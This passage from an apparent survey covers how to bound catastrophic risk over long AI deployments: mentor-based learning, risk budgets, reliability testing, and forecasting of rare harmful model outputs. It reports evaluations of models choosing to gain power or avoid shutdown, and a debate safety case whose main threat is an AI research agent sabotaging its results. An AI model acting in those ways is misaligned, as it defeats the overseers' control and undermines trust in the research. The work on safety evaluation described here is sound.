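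For real-valued limits, this result also restricts how fast any program can learn. If a program's chance of an error after m requests fell as fast as 1/(m(log m)²) for every limit, the chances would have a finite sum. By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, its errors would then stop for every limit, which no program can achieve.

A program may stop making errors without being able to tell that it has made its last one. Suppose the limit is ½ and, after 1,000 requests, the program reports that it will make no more errors. If the limit had been higher by a billionth, the program would almost certainly have seen the same 1,000 answers and made the same report. Eventually a request will fall between the two limits, and the program's prediction for that request will be wrong under one of them. By contrast, once the file assistant has seen a batch of 412 files succeed and one of 413 fail, it can identify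 the limit exactly and will make no more errors.

Wu and Santhanam call a problem learnable if, for any small η, the program has a stopping rule that eventually applies, after which the chance of any further error is less than η. A later version, *Prediction with Finitely Many Errors Almost Surely* (Wu and Santhanam, 2021), completely characterises the learnable problems for independent samples from one distribution, but leaves the general case open.

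One of their examples is an insurer who must name an upper bound for each claim before it arrives. Suppose claims are in whole dollars and the largest possible claim is finite but unknown. An insurer who always names the largest claim so far will fail only finitely often, because each failure raises the bound by at least a dollar. But the insurer has no stopping rule and can never be confident that it has had its last failure, because any record of claims is also compatible with a very rare claim a thousand times larger.

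### Asking a mentor

All these learners learn by making errors. Plaut and colleagues (2024) instead let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the survival probability. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks to go to zero as the horizon grows.

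The learner never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It has to infer from the mentor's past answers which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization: if the mentor would choose some action for input x′, taking that action for input x increases the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, compared with the mentor's own choice for x.

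Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that if the share of inputs a learner asks the mentor about goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. The mentor can therefore be perfectly safe while the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections and picks the safe action in each at random, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer the safe action in another. Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the learner chooses wrongly in about half of the rounds that fall in them, or 450,000. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of one in 40,000. If the deployment could continue after each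 catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 11. The chance of surviving all million rounds without one is about one in 77,000.

Their second theorem is positive, but it requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the adversary picks only a distribution for each input and can't concentrate it too much on any small region. The learner combines two methods:

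- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually acts on one drawn according to the weights. It also asks at random and reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed with the mentor. This keeps the number of errors low.
- Before acting, it looks for the most similar past input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If even that one is too far away, it asks. This limits the risk of each error.

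The number of errors still grows, but the risk of each one shrinks faster, so the total extra risk goes to zero. The speed depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe an input. The table shows the powers of T in the two bounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Measurements | Rounds | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.01 | 10% |
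| 1 | 1 billion | 0.001 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 0.37 | 61% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 0.27 | 52% |

With ten measurements, the guarantee is close to useless at any realistic horizon. With one measurement, the mentor answers 32 million questions in a billion rounds. The share of rounds that require a question falls over time, but the number of questions grows without limit, so the mentor's total work keeps rising instead of the total harm.

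For inputs with one measurement, Plaut and colleagues also give a method with explicit constants, which works even if an adversary picks every input. It divides the input range into g equal intervals, asks the mentor the first time an input falls in each interval, and copies that answer for later inputs there. Once it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in two and asks again. For a dose limit between 0 and 1 with L = 1, it asks at most 5g questions over T rounds, and its regret is at most 4T/g². Keeping the regret to 0.01 takes up to 100√T questions, which is 100,000 for a million rounds and 3.2 million for a billion.

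This method handles the halving adversary, although no mistake bound exists for these rules. In round k, the request is within 1/2^k of the limit, so by local generalization a wrong answer adds at most 1/2^k to the risk. If the learner asks in the first ten rounds, all its later errors together add less than 0.001.

Local generalization is also the assumption most likely to fail. In the file assistant's case, changing one character can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that wipes the disk. Plaut and colleagues prove that if any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, the learner cannot succeed, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. In their 2025 paper, they reply with an example from X-rays. If the cancer risk jumps when a spot grows from 3 mm to 3.1 mm, a good description of the images should not represent the two as similar. The learner doesn't need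 to have this description, but it does need to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's own risk. A mentor with a one-in-a-billion risk per round has a 37% chance of surviving a billion rounds, so a regret of 0.01 guarantees the learner a 36% chance. For catastrophes that can happen more than once, a version of the theorem adds up the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival. The learner's expected number of catastrophes then exceeds the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero.

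### When nobody knows the horizon

Total regret can go to zero even though a learner can't undo risk it has already taken. Plaut and colleagues explain that regret falls as the horizon T grows, not as the time step t advances. The learner knows T at the start, so one that expects a billion rounds sets its parameters to be more careful from the first round than one that expects a million. If the mentor is optimal, the learner's accumulated risk can't fall during a run.

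Many developers don't know how long a system will run. The 2025 paper mentions a standard remedy, the doubling trick, in which the learner plans for some number of rounds, then restarts with a plan for twice as many each time. This works well for sublinear regret, but when the regret in each phase goes to zero as the phases get longer, the total over all phases doesn't. In the dose example, if the learner sets g to T^(2/3), the regret bound is 4/T^(1/3), which is 0.004 for a known horizon of a billion rounds. If the learner instead starts with a phase of a million rounds and keeps doubling, the bound is 0.04 for the first phase alone and 0.19 for all the phases together. The total bound holds however long the system runs, but it doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.

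To get a smaller cap, the learner has to be more careful in the early phases and still ask enough in the later ones. It needs a rule for dividing a fixed total risk among an unlimited number of phases.

### Spending a fixed risk budget

A developer who will accept a total risk δ can allow round t a risk of at most

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these allowances add up to δ. By the union bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most δ however long the deployment runs, and the expected number of catastrophes is also at most δ.

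Wu and Santhanam divide a budget similarly in one of their proofs, allowing phase j of a series of tests to err with probability η/2^(j+1). Halving the allowance each phase is sensible when phases double in length, because the allowance per round then also falls roughly as 1/t². Halving it every round would reduce it to almost zero after a hundred rounds.

With δ at 1%, the allowances shrink quickly:

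| Round | Allowed risk | Safety margin needed if errors have a bell-shaped distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.2 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 6 in a billion | 6.2 |
| 1 million | 6 in 10^15 | 8.1 |
| 1 billion | 6 in 10^21 | 9.6 |

The last column uses a standard upper bound on the chance of a large error, e^(−m²/2) for a margin of m standard deviations. If that bound holds, tripling the margin is enough to stay within the budget for a billion rounds. The margin must grow much faster if large errors are more common. If the chance of an error larger than the margin falls only in proportion to one over the margin, the margin in round 1,000 has to be a million times what it was in round 1.

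The formula also assumes that the developer can reduce the risk in each round to δ_t. Suppose the hardware has a one-in-a-billion chance per round of a fault that causes a catastrophe. After about 2,500 rounds, δ_t drops below that level, and from then on no margin is wide enough to meet it.

Learning from experience usually doesn't reduce risk fast enough to meet the schedule. The filter that keeps learning has an error bound of d/t in round t, far above an allowance that shrinks as 1/t². For real-valued dose limits, no learner can reduce its chance of error even to order 1/(t(log t)²). To meet the schedule, the system has to ask or decline to act in more and more doubtful cases. A round in which it does nothing dangerous uses none of the budget, so a developer can apply the schedule only to risky actions and count only those in t.

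In the dose example, the learner could apply the schedule to phases, allowing phase k a regret of 0.01 × 6/(π²k²). If the first phase lasts 1,000 rounds and each later phase is twice as long as the one before, the total regret never exceeds 0.01. But the bound permits a question in every round for the first four million rounds, and about 170 million questions in the first billion. If the horizon were known in advance, 3.2 million questions would be enough. A method that reused the mentor's answers from earlier phases would probably need fewer questions than the phased bound permits.

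### Worlds without resets, and learners without mentors

The mentor model covers only avoiding catastrophe, so a learner could satisfy it without doing anything useful if the mentor did nothing useful either. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues added ordinary rewards and let actions change what the learner faces next, with no resets and with some situations it can never return to. Regret in this setting is the difference between the rewards the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and those the learner earns. A learner that goes through the wrong one of two doors therefore keeps accumulating regret for as long as it stays there.

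Under similar assumptions, they prove that both this regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. With one measurement, both grow roughly as T^(3/4), or 5.6 million in a billion rounds, again ignoring constants. The extra risk in their version of the catastrophe model still goes to zero, but as 1/T^(1/4) instead of 1/T^(1/3). In the new result, the total for catastrophes therefore goes to zero, while lost reward has a sublinear bound, which suits losses that later rounds can make up for.

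A mentor may not be available for every copy of a widely used system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round the learner either abstains, which earns nothing and is always safe, or follows a policy it already has. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well on familiar inputs, and its reward can change only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

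Abstaining is safe but teaches the learner nothing. One of the paper's theorems shows that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the familiar infinite. Another shows that caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs in a million-round run lie at a distance of a million, and L is 1. The policy might earn 1 in every round or lose 999,999 in every round, and the learner has no way to tell which. If both are equally likely, the learner loses about 500,000 on average if it acts even once, and forgoes 500,000 on average if it never acts.

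Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs. Even there, it doesn't act where its experience already shows that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer horizons. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, the regret is sublinear. This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor, because the total loss can keep growing. The learner still finds out where its policy is harmful by acting there, but it avoids inputs where one trial could be ruinous.

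### Zero violations of a budget above zero

Some algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes guarantee no violations at all, even though the safety costs are unknown at the start. Plaut and colleagues cite Liu et al. (2021) and Stradi et al. (2024) as examples. These algorithms need no mentor, but they assume regular resets, observable costs, and a known policy that stays strictly below the budget.

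Liaw and Plaut explain that such results usually also need a limit on how bad one round can be, and a known amount of slack between the safe policy and the budget. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.01 collisions a day, a known routine that averages 0.005, and never more than one collision a day. It can try a completely unknown routine on one randomly chosen day in 200. Even if that routine always ends in a collision, the average is

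0.995 × 0.005 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.009975,

which is within the budget. With less slack the robot has to experiment less often, so it learns more slowly.

A budget of b allows bT catastrophes on average even with zero violation, so for a long deployment it hardly matters whether the total violation is zero or a constant. With a budget of zero, the robot can never try a routine that might cause a collision.

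Developers can avoid this problem if they know exactly which actions are catastrophic, as some other work assumes. The system can then exclude those actions, so it has nothing to learn about safety.

The table sets these guarantees side by side.

| Guarantee | What it caps | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littlestone's mistake bound | Total errors, at d for every horizon | A known class of finite Littlestone dimension with a rule that is always right; the right answer after every round | Up to d errors, any of which may be catastrophic |
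| Finitely many errors (Bousquet and colleagues; Wu and Santhanam) | Errors on each run, with no common cap | No infinite Littlestone tree, or a true rule from a list fixed in advance | An unknown number of errors, often with no sign that they are over |
| Asking a mentor (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) | Risk beyond the mentor's, which goes to zero as T grows | A safe mentor, local generalization, a learnable policy and a known horizon | Questions, whose number grows without limit |
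| The mentor without resets (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | The same risk, and the average loss of reward | As above, with rewards and irreversible changes | Questions, and a total loss of reward that can keep growing |
| Abstaining without a mentor (Liaw and Plaut) | Average loss only | A safe way to do nothing, a policy that works on familiar inputs, and independent inputs from a fixed distribution | Missed opportunities on unfamiliar inputs, and some harmful trials |
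| A risk budget that shrinks as 1/t² | The chance of any catastrophe, at δ for every horizon | A way to keep each round's risk within its allowance | Wider margins, more questions or more inaction over time |
| Zero constraint violation | Expected catastrophes, at bT | A known safe policy with known slack, resets and observed costs | Slow learning when slack is small, and no experiments when b is zero |

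## What testing can show about a whole deployment

To keep the file assistant within a risk budget, its maker has to know how risky each task is. The maker can estimate this by running the assistant on many test tasks and counting the erasures. For a careful system the count will usually be zero, which puts an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### No failures in n tests

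Suppose the assistant completes n independent test tasks without an erasure, and the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks it will meet in use. If its chance of an erasure on each task is p, it had a chance of (1 − p)^n of passing. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Multiplying by the horizon gives a limit on the expected count:

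E[N_T] ≤ 3T/n.

After a million clean tests, the upper limit on the expected number of erasures is three in a deployment of a million tasks and 3,000 in a deployment of a billion. To lower the limit to one, the maker needs n = 3T clean tests, or three for every task in the deployment. Lowering it to 0.01 takes 300 for every task.

The 95% means that an assistant with a failure chance above 3/n passes the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of the assistants that pass are below that limit, because that share also depends on which assistants are tested. If a company submits only assistants above the limit, every one that passes is above it.

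Road deaths show how slow such tests can be. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that it takes 275 million miles of test driving without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is at most about one per hundred million miles. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the deployed fleet then drove a billion miles a year, the test would show, with the same confidence, only that expected deaths were at most about 11 a year.

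### When the rate itself is uncertain

An upper limit on p doesn't give the probability of survival. To calculate that, an assessor has to decide how likely each value of p was before the tests. The simplest choice, called a uniform prior, treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the assessor weights each value by its chance of passing, (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next T rounds are also free of failures is then

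∫(1 − p)^(n+T) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + 1 + T),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. When T equals n, this is about one half, so a million clean tests give an even chance of another million clean tasks. The table compares this with an assistant whose p is exactly one in a million.

| Further rounds | Survival if p is exactly one in a million | Survival after a million clean tests, with a uniform prior |
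|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 million | 37% | 50% |
| 10 million | 0.0045% | 9.1% |
| 1 billion | about 5 × 10^−435 | 0.1% |

Survival falls more slowly in the last column because that column averages over many possible assistants. The risky ones tend to fail early, so an assistant that is still running is probably one of the safer ones. After t further clean rounds, the assessor's probability of a failure in the next round is 1/(n + t + 2). This shrinks as t grows because the assessor is learning about the assistant, whose actual risk stays the same. If the assessor already knows p, a clean record adds no information, and the probability of failure is the same in every round.

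The expected count is almost the same in both cases. After a million clean tests, the average value of p is about one in a million, so the assessor should expect about 1,000 erasures in a billion tasks. Like the shared fault in the earlier example, uncertainty about the rate concentrates the expected failures in the cases where p is high.

### How much the starting beliefs matter

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic when failures are absent or very rare, because it adds unjustified assumptions. This can happen even though the prior may seem harsh, since it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that p is below one in a million.

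Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, quantify this optimism. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough to claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. They then keep only three facts from that prior, which are the chances that the probability of failure per demand is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher than that. Under the least favourable prior that fits these facts, the same claim requires 46,861 clean tests.

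The requirement rises tenfold because the uniform prior spreads most of its weight over failure chances such as 10% or 50%, which a few dozen tests rule out. By their formula, the least favourable prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure chance of about one in 4,200, which takes far more tests to rule out. A single failure in testing raises the total to 52,320 demands, on the cautious assumption that fixing the fault doesn't make the program more reliable. With some priors, no number of failure-free tests is enough after one failure.

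Some programs may have no faults, and this possibility matters most in long deployments. Suppose an assessor gives a very simple program a 50% chance of being perfect and assumes the worst about p if it isn't. After n clean tests, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives at least an 83% chance of surviving n more rounds, and at least a 50% chance of surviving any number of rounds. With a uniform prior, the chance of survival goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

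*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this idea to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may be simple enough to be perfect, meaning free of faults. If the system can't be perfect and its test results may be correlated, a very long clean record can reduce confidence that p is below a given limit, presumably because strong correlation explains the record as well as a low failure rate does. Clean tests never have this effect if the system may be perfect. It would be hard to argue that a language model is perfect, because its output is partly random and many queries have a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

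### Failure rates too low to test

A common target for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this target isn't unreasonable, because even at that rate a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But without other strong evidence, an assessor would need to see about a billion failure-free hours before giving a system an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

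Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work out how long such tests would take. They assume a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 computers tested at once. They say the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten.

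Engineers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one of the six programs that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug they would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

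Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs causing the most failures usually appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In one command-and-control system, the time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new and worse bug.

Other kinds of evidence don't establish ultra-reliability either. If a company's methods produced ultra-reliable systems in all five earlier projects, a uniform prior on their success rate gives only a 6/7 chance that they will do so in the next one. A mathematical proof covers only a description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in use.

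Testing is more feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. This doesn't help with flight control, which handles at least ten inputs a second.

Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. If the checker detects only half of all erasures, n clean tests limit p to 6/n instead of 3/n. If it can't detect some type of erasure, the tests give no limit for that type. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set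 a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because that limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

A small doubt of this kind can outweigh a very good test result. In a talk, Strigini (2025) imagined an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions but sees a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The average chance of failure per mission is about one in a thousand. Over a million missions, the expected number of failures is about 1,000, compared with 0.1 if the assessor were certain of the better figure.

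### Building confidence during operation

An operator can also collect evidence after release. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a gradual roll-out in which safe operation so far justifies each extension. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how this works for self-driving vehicles. At each stage, the operator calculates a cautious lower limit on the chance of avoiding failures over a limited period ahead, and this limit rises as the vehicles operate longer without failures.

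The formula for a uniform prior gives a rough idea of the pace, although their method uses more cautious priors. After a million clean rounds, the next 10,000 rounds have about a 1% chance of containing a failure. After ten million, the next 100,000 have the same chance. If an operator accepts a 1% risk at each stage, going from a million rounds to a billion takes about 690 stages. The chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.1%, the same as if the operator had released the system to everyone at once.

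Going slowly helps because the operator can stop after the first failure, as with an update sent to a few copies first. It helps against a terminal catastrophe only if the operator sees a less serious warning sign first.

The record is weaker evidence about a new version of the software. Some later work carries evidence over from the old version by assuming that the new one is an improvement. A developer who replaces a language model would have to justify that assumption for the specific harm in question, since a new model can be better at most tasks but worse at handling files.

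### Tests against a billion users

A one-in-a-billion failure rate looks less reassuring with more than a billion active users, the number OpenAI claimed in 2026. If a billion users each sent one query a week, that rate would produce about 52 failures a year. ChatGPT actually received far more queries than that, about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and at that volume the same rate would produce about 940 failures a year.

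To put an upper bound of one on the expected number of failures over that year, a tester would need about 2.8 trillion tests without a failure, equal to three years of the service's traffic. A thousand such tests would give a bound of 2.8 billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will therefore appear after release. An OpenAI method estimates how often a model misbehaves on queries like those in real use, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it also becomes imprecise when events are rare enough.

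### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A test with no failures shows only that each answer was acceptable. Jones and colleagues learn more from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour.

Suppose users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_n. The worst-query risk is the largest of these. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once:

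1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Jones and colleagues forecast the probability that a behaviour occurs at least once during a deployment, which is one minus the survival probability for that behaviour. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose probability of eliciting the behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold.

All three depend on queries too rare to appear in the test, so the method has to extrapolate. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard distributions for extreme values. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

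If we write p as 10^−k, the rule is that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the k of the most dangerous query by the same factor. In this invented example, k is 6 for the most dangerous query in 100 and 4 for the most dangerous in 1,000, so the factor is ⅔.

| Most dangerous query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
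| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 45% | forecast |

On this forecast, the most dangerous 1% of queries would produce about 1.3 bad answers per million queries and 1,300 per billion. If each test used a thousand queries, only about one test in 750 would contain such an answer. The forecast can extrapolate further beyond the test data than the 3/n rule because it adds an assumption about the shape of the tail, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

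### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for information about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Jones and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, mostly measuring the chance that a model would give one specific harmful answer. They compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into typical factors of error.

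| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Gumbel error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, specific harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47 times | 235 times |
| Aggregate risk, specific harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19 times | 330 times |
| Worst-query risk, any useful instructions | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.5 times | too little data |
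| Worst-query risk, misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Across all the settings in the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Since the typical error was a factor of 47, some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

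The third row is closer to real misuse because it counts any answer that contains a key piece of information. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, they correctly forecast this 75% of the time.

For the last row, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The typical error rose to a factor of about 1.5 when none of the instructions in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They caution that answers to such questions may not match what the model does in more open-ended situations.

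### Limits of the forecasts

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that users may find new uses for it. An attacker who finds an effective query can also publish it, and thousands of people may then send it.

The fit also depends heavily on a few numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores cover only the range from the top query in 100 to the top query in 1,000. If the top query in 1,000 in the invented example had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 0.13%.

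Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test set, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would take six. They think this would require only slightly more extrapolation, but they haven't tested it. In a separate experiment, they used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks. Those forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, and the overestimates grew as they forecast further beyond the test set.

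Three papers from 2026 build on this work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* presents a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities directly, which could improve the inputs to the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast the worst-query risk in the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but the simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* trains the agent itself so that a small set of tasks gives a good forecast of its worst cases. An agent trained this way could still cause serious harm, but its developer would have a better chance of finding out before release.

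Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. Using fresh queries would make the forecast less sensitive to changes in how people use the model. If the harm is irreversible, the developer would have to stop the deployment while the forecast risk was still low, before any failure had confirmed the forecast.

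## How safety arguments move from a rate to a total

A developer with a clean test record or a low forecast will want to conclude that the whole deployment is safe. The simplest argument for this has three steps:

1. In every round, the chance of a catastrophe is at most ε.
2. ε is very small.
3. Therefore the deployment is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The first two steps limit the expected number of catastrophes to εT, but they put no limit on T. The argument needs another premise, which is that the harm this rate allows over the whole deployment is acceptable. A developer can supply it with

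- a fixed horizon that is short enough to keep εT small,
- per-round probabilities that fall fast enough to have a small sum,
- failures that people can make up for, or
- withdrawal of the system after its first failure.

### Fixing the horizon

If the file assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance of an erasure on each task and does a million tasks, the chance of any erasure is at most one in a thousand. This argument is valid if the million is a limit on the number of tasks rather than a sales forecast. The maker could enforce the limit with a licence that expires after a million tasks, counted across all copies.

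A company can make a long horizon look short by splitting it up. Suppose it releases 20 versions of a system and accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe from each. Every version may have a sound safety argument, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18% if the versions fail independently and could be as high as 20% if they don't. The same is true if 20 companies each release one system with a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

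*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. According to the paper, work on AI alignment rarely does this well enough, and mostly tries to justify a finished system at release, with monitoring afterwards.

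### Never even once

Evidence from before release usually supports a single constant ε. To show that the risks add up to a small total, a developer also needs evidence that they keep falling after release, and a decline proportional to 1/t is too slow.

Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) aims for no risk at all. Christiano uses "catastrophe" only for events so bad that people won't accept even one. He scores a learner separately on its chance of ever causing a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it doesn't. No amount of reward can offset a catastrophe, so his argument starts with a target for the total number of catastrophes.

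Before each real episode, an adversary program invents situations and tries to make the agent do something catastrophic. An overseer judges the results. If the agent fails a trial, it trains on that failure and the trials start again. The agent may begin the real episode only after it passes N trials in a row.

In the ideal version, the search covers every possible situation, so if it finds no catastrophe, no risk remains. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so the practical version relies on the adversary finding a catastrophe whenever the real world could produce one. If the adversary does no better than random sampling, N trials without a catastrophe bound the risk per episode only at about 3/N, by the rule for failure-free tests. A thousand such trials give a bound of 0.3%, and an agent with that risk has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe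 within a thousand episodes. The sum of these bounds over all episodes would be finite if N grew as the square of the episode number, but the thousandth episode would then need a million times as many trials as the first. Christiano doubts that adversarial training can work on its own.

Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever happens to it. A commenter objected that if the world can do anything and the overseer judges only by outcomes, every policy leads to a catastrophe in some world. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem by counting an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle. The count can therefore stay at zero while people suffer irreversible harm in situations the agent could not fairly be expected to handle.

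### Failures that people can make up for

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* covers the other half of the problem, where only average behaviour matters. To bound the total loss at order ρk√T, Christiano values each decision by the future that would follow if the system behaved well from then on. The total loss is then the sum of the losses from each decision, including its lasting effects.

The failures therefore don't all have to be reversible, as long as the harm from each one and its consequences is small compared with what is at stake. Whether it is small depends on whose stakes count. Losing one family's photographs is a minor loss for the company that makes the file assistant but a major one for the family.

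The delay before retraining, k, is counted in decisions rather than hours. If a thousand copies each make ten decisions a minute and retraining takes a day, k is about 14 million. With ten thousand copies, k would be about 144 million, and the possible damage before retraining, ρk, would also be ten times larger. A low-stakes deployment can therefore become high-stakes just by growing. Christiano also requires that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control from people, and no amount of evidence about a single decision can establish that.

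### A safety case that tolerates some errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply low-stakes reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and both systems learn from the result. The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
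- Systems that play it well give mostly correct answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate at or below ε after release.
- The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The three-step argument lacks this last premise, which Buhl and colleagues defend by appealing to how the deployment is designed. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they analyse is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. They assume that every error does as much damage as possible, but argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run.

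Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is one in a thousand and Z is 50. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average, well below 50. Whether that is safe depends on how the bad actions are spread.

| How the bad actions fall | Chance of sabotage in a run | Expected sabotaged papers in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
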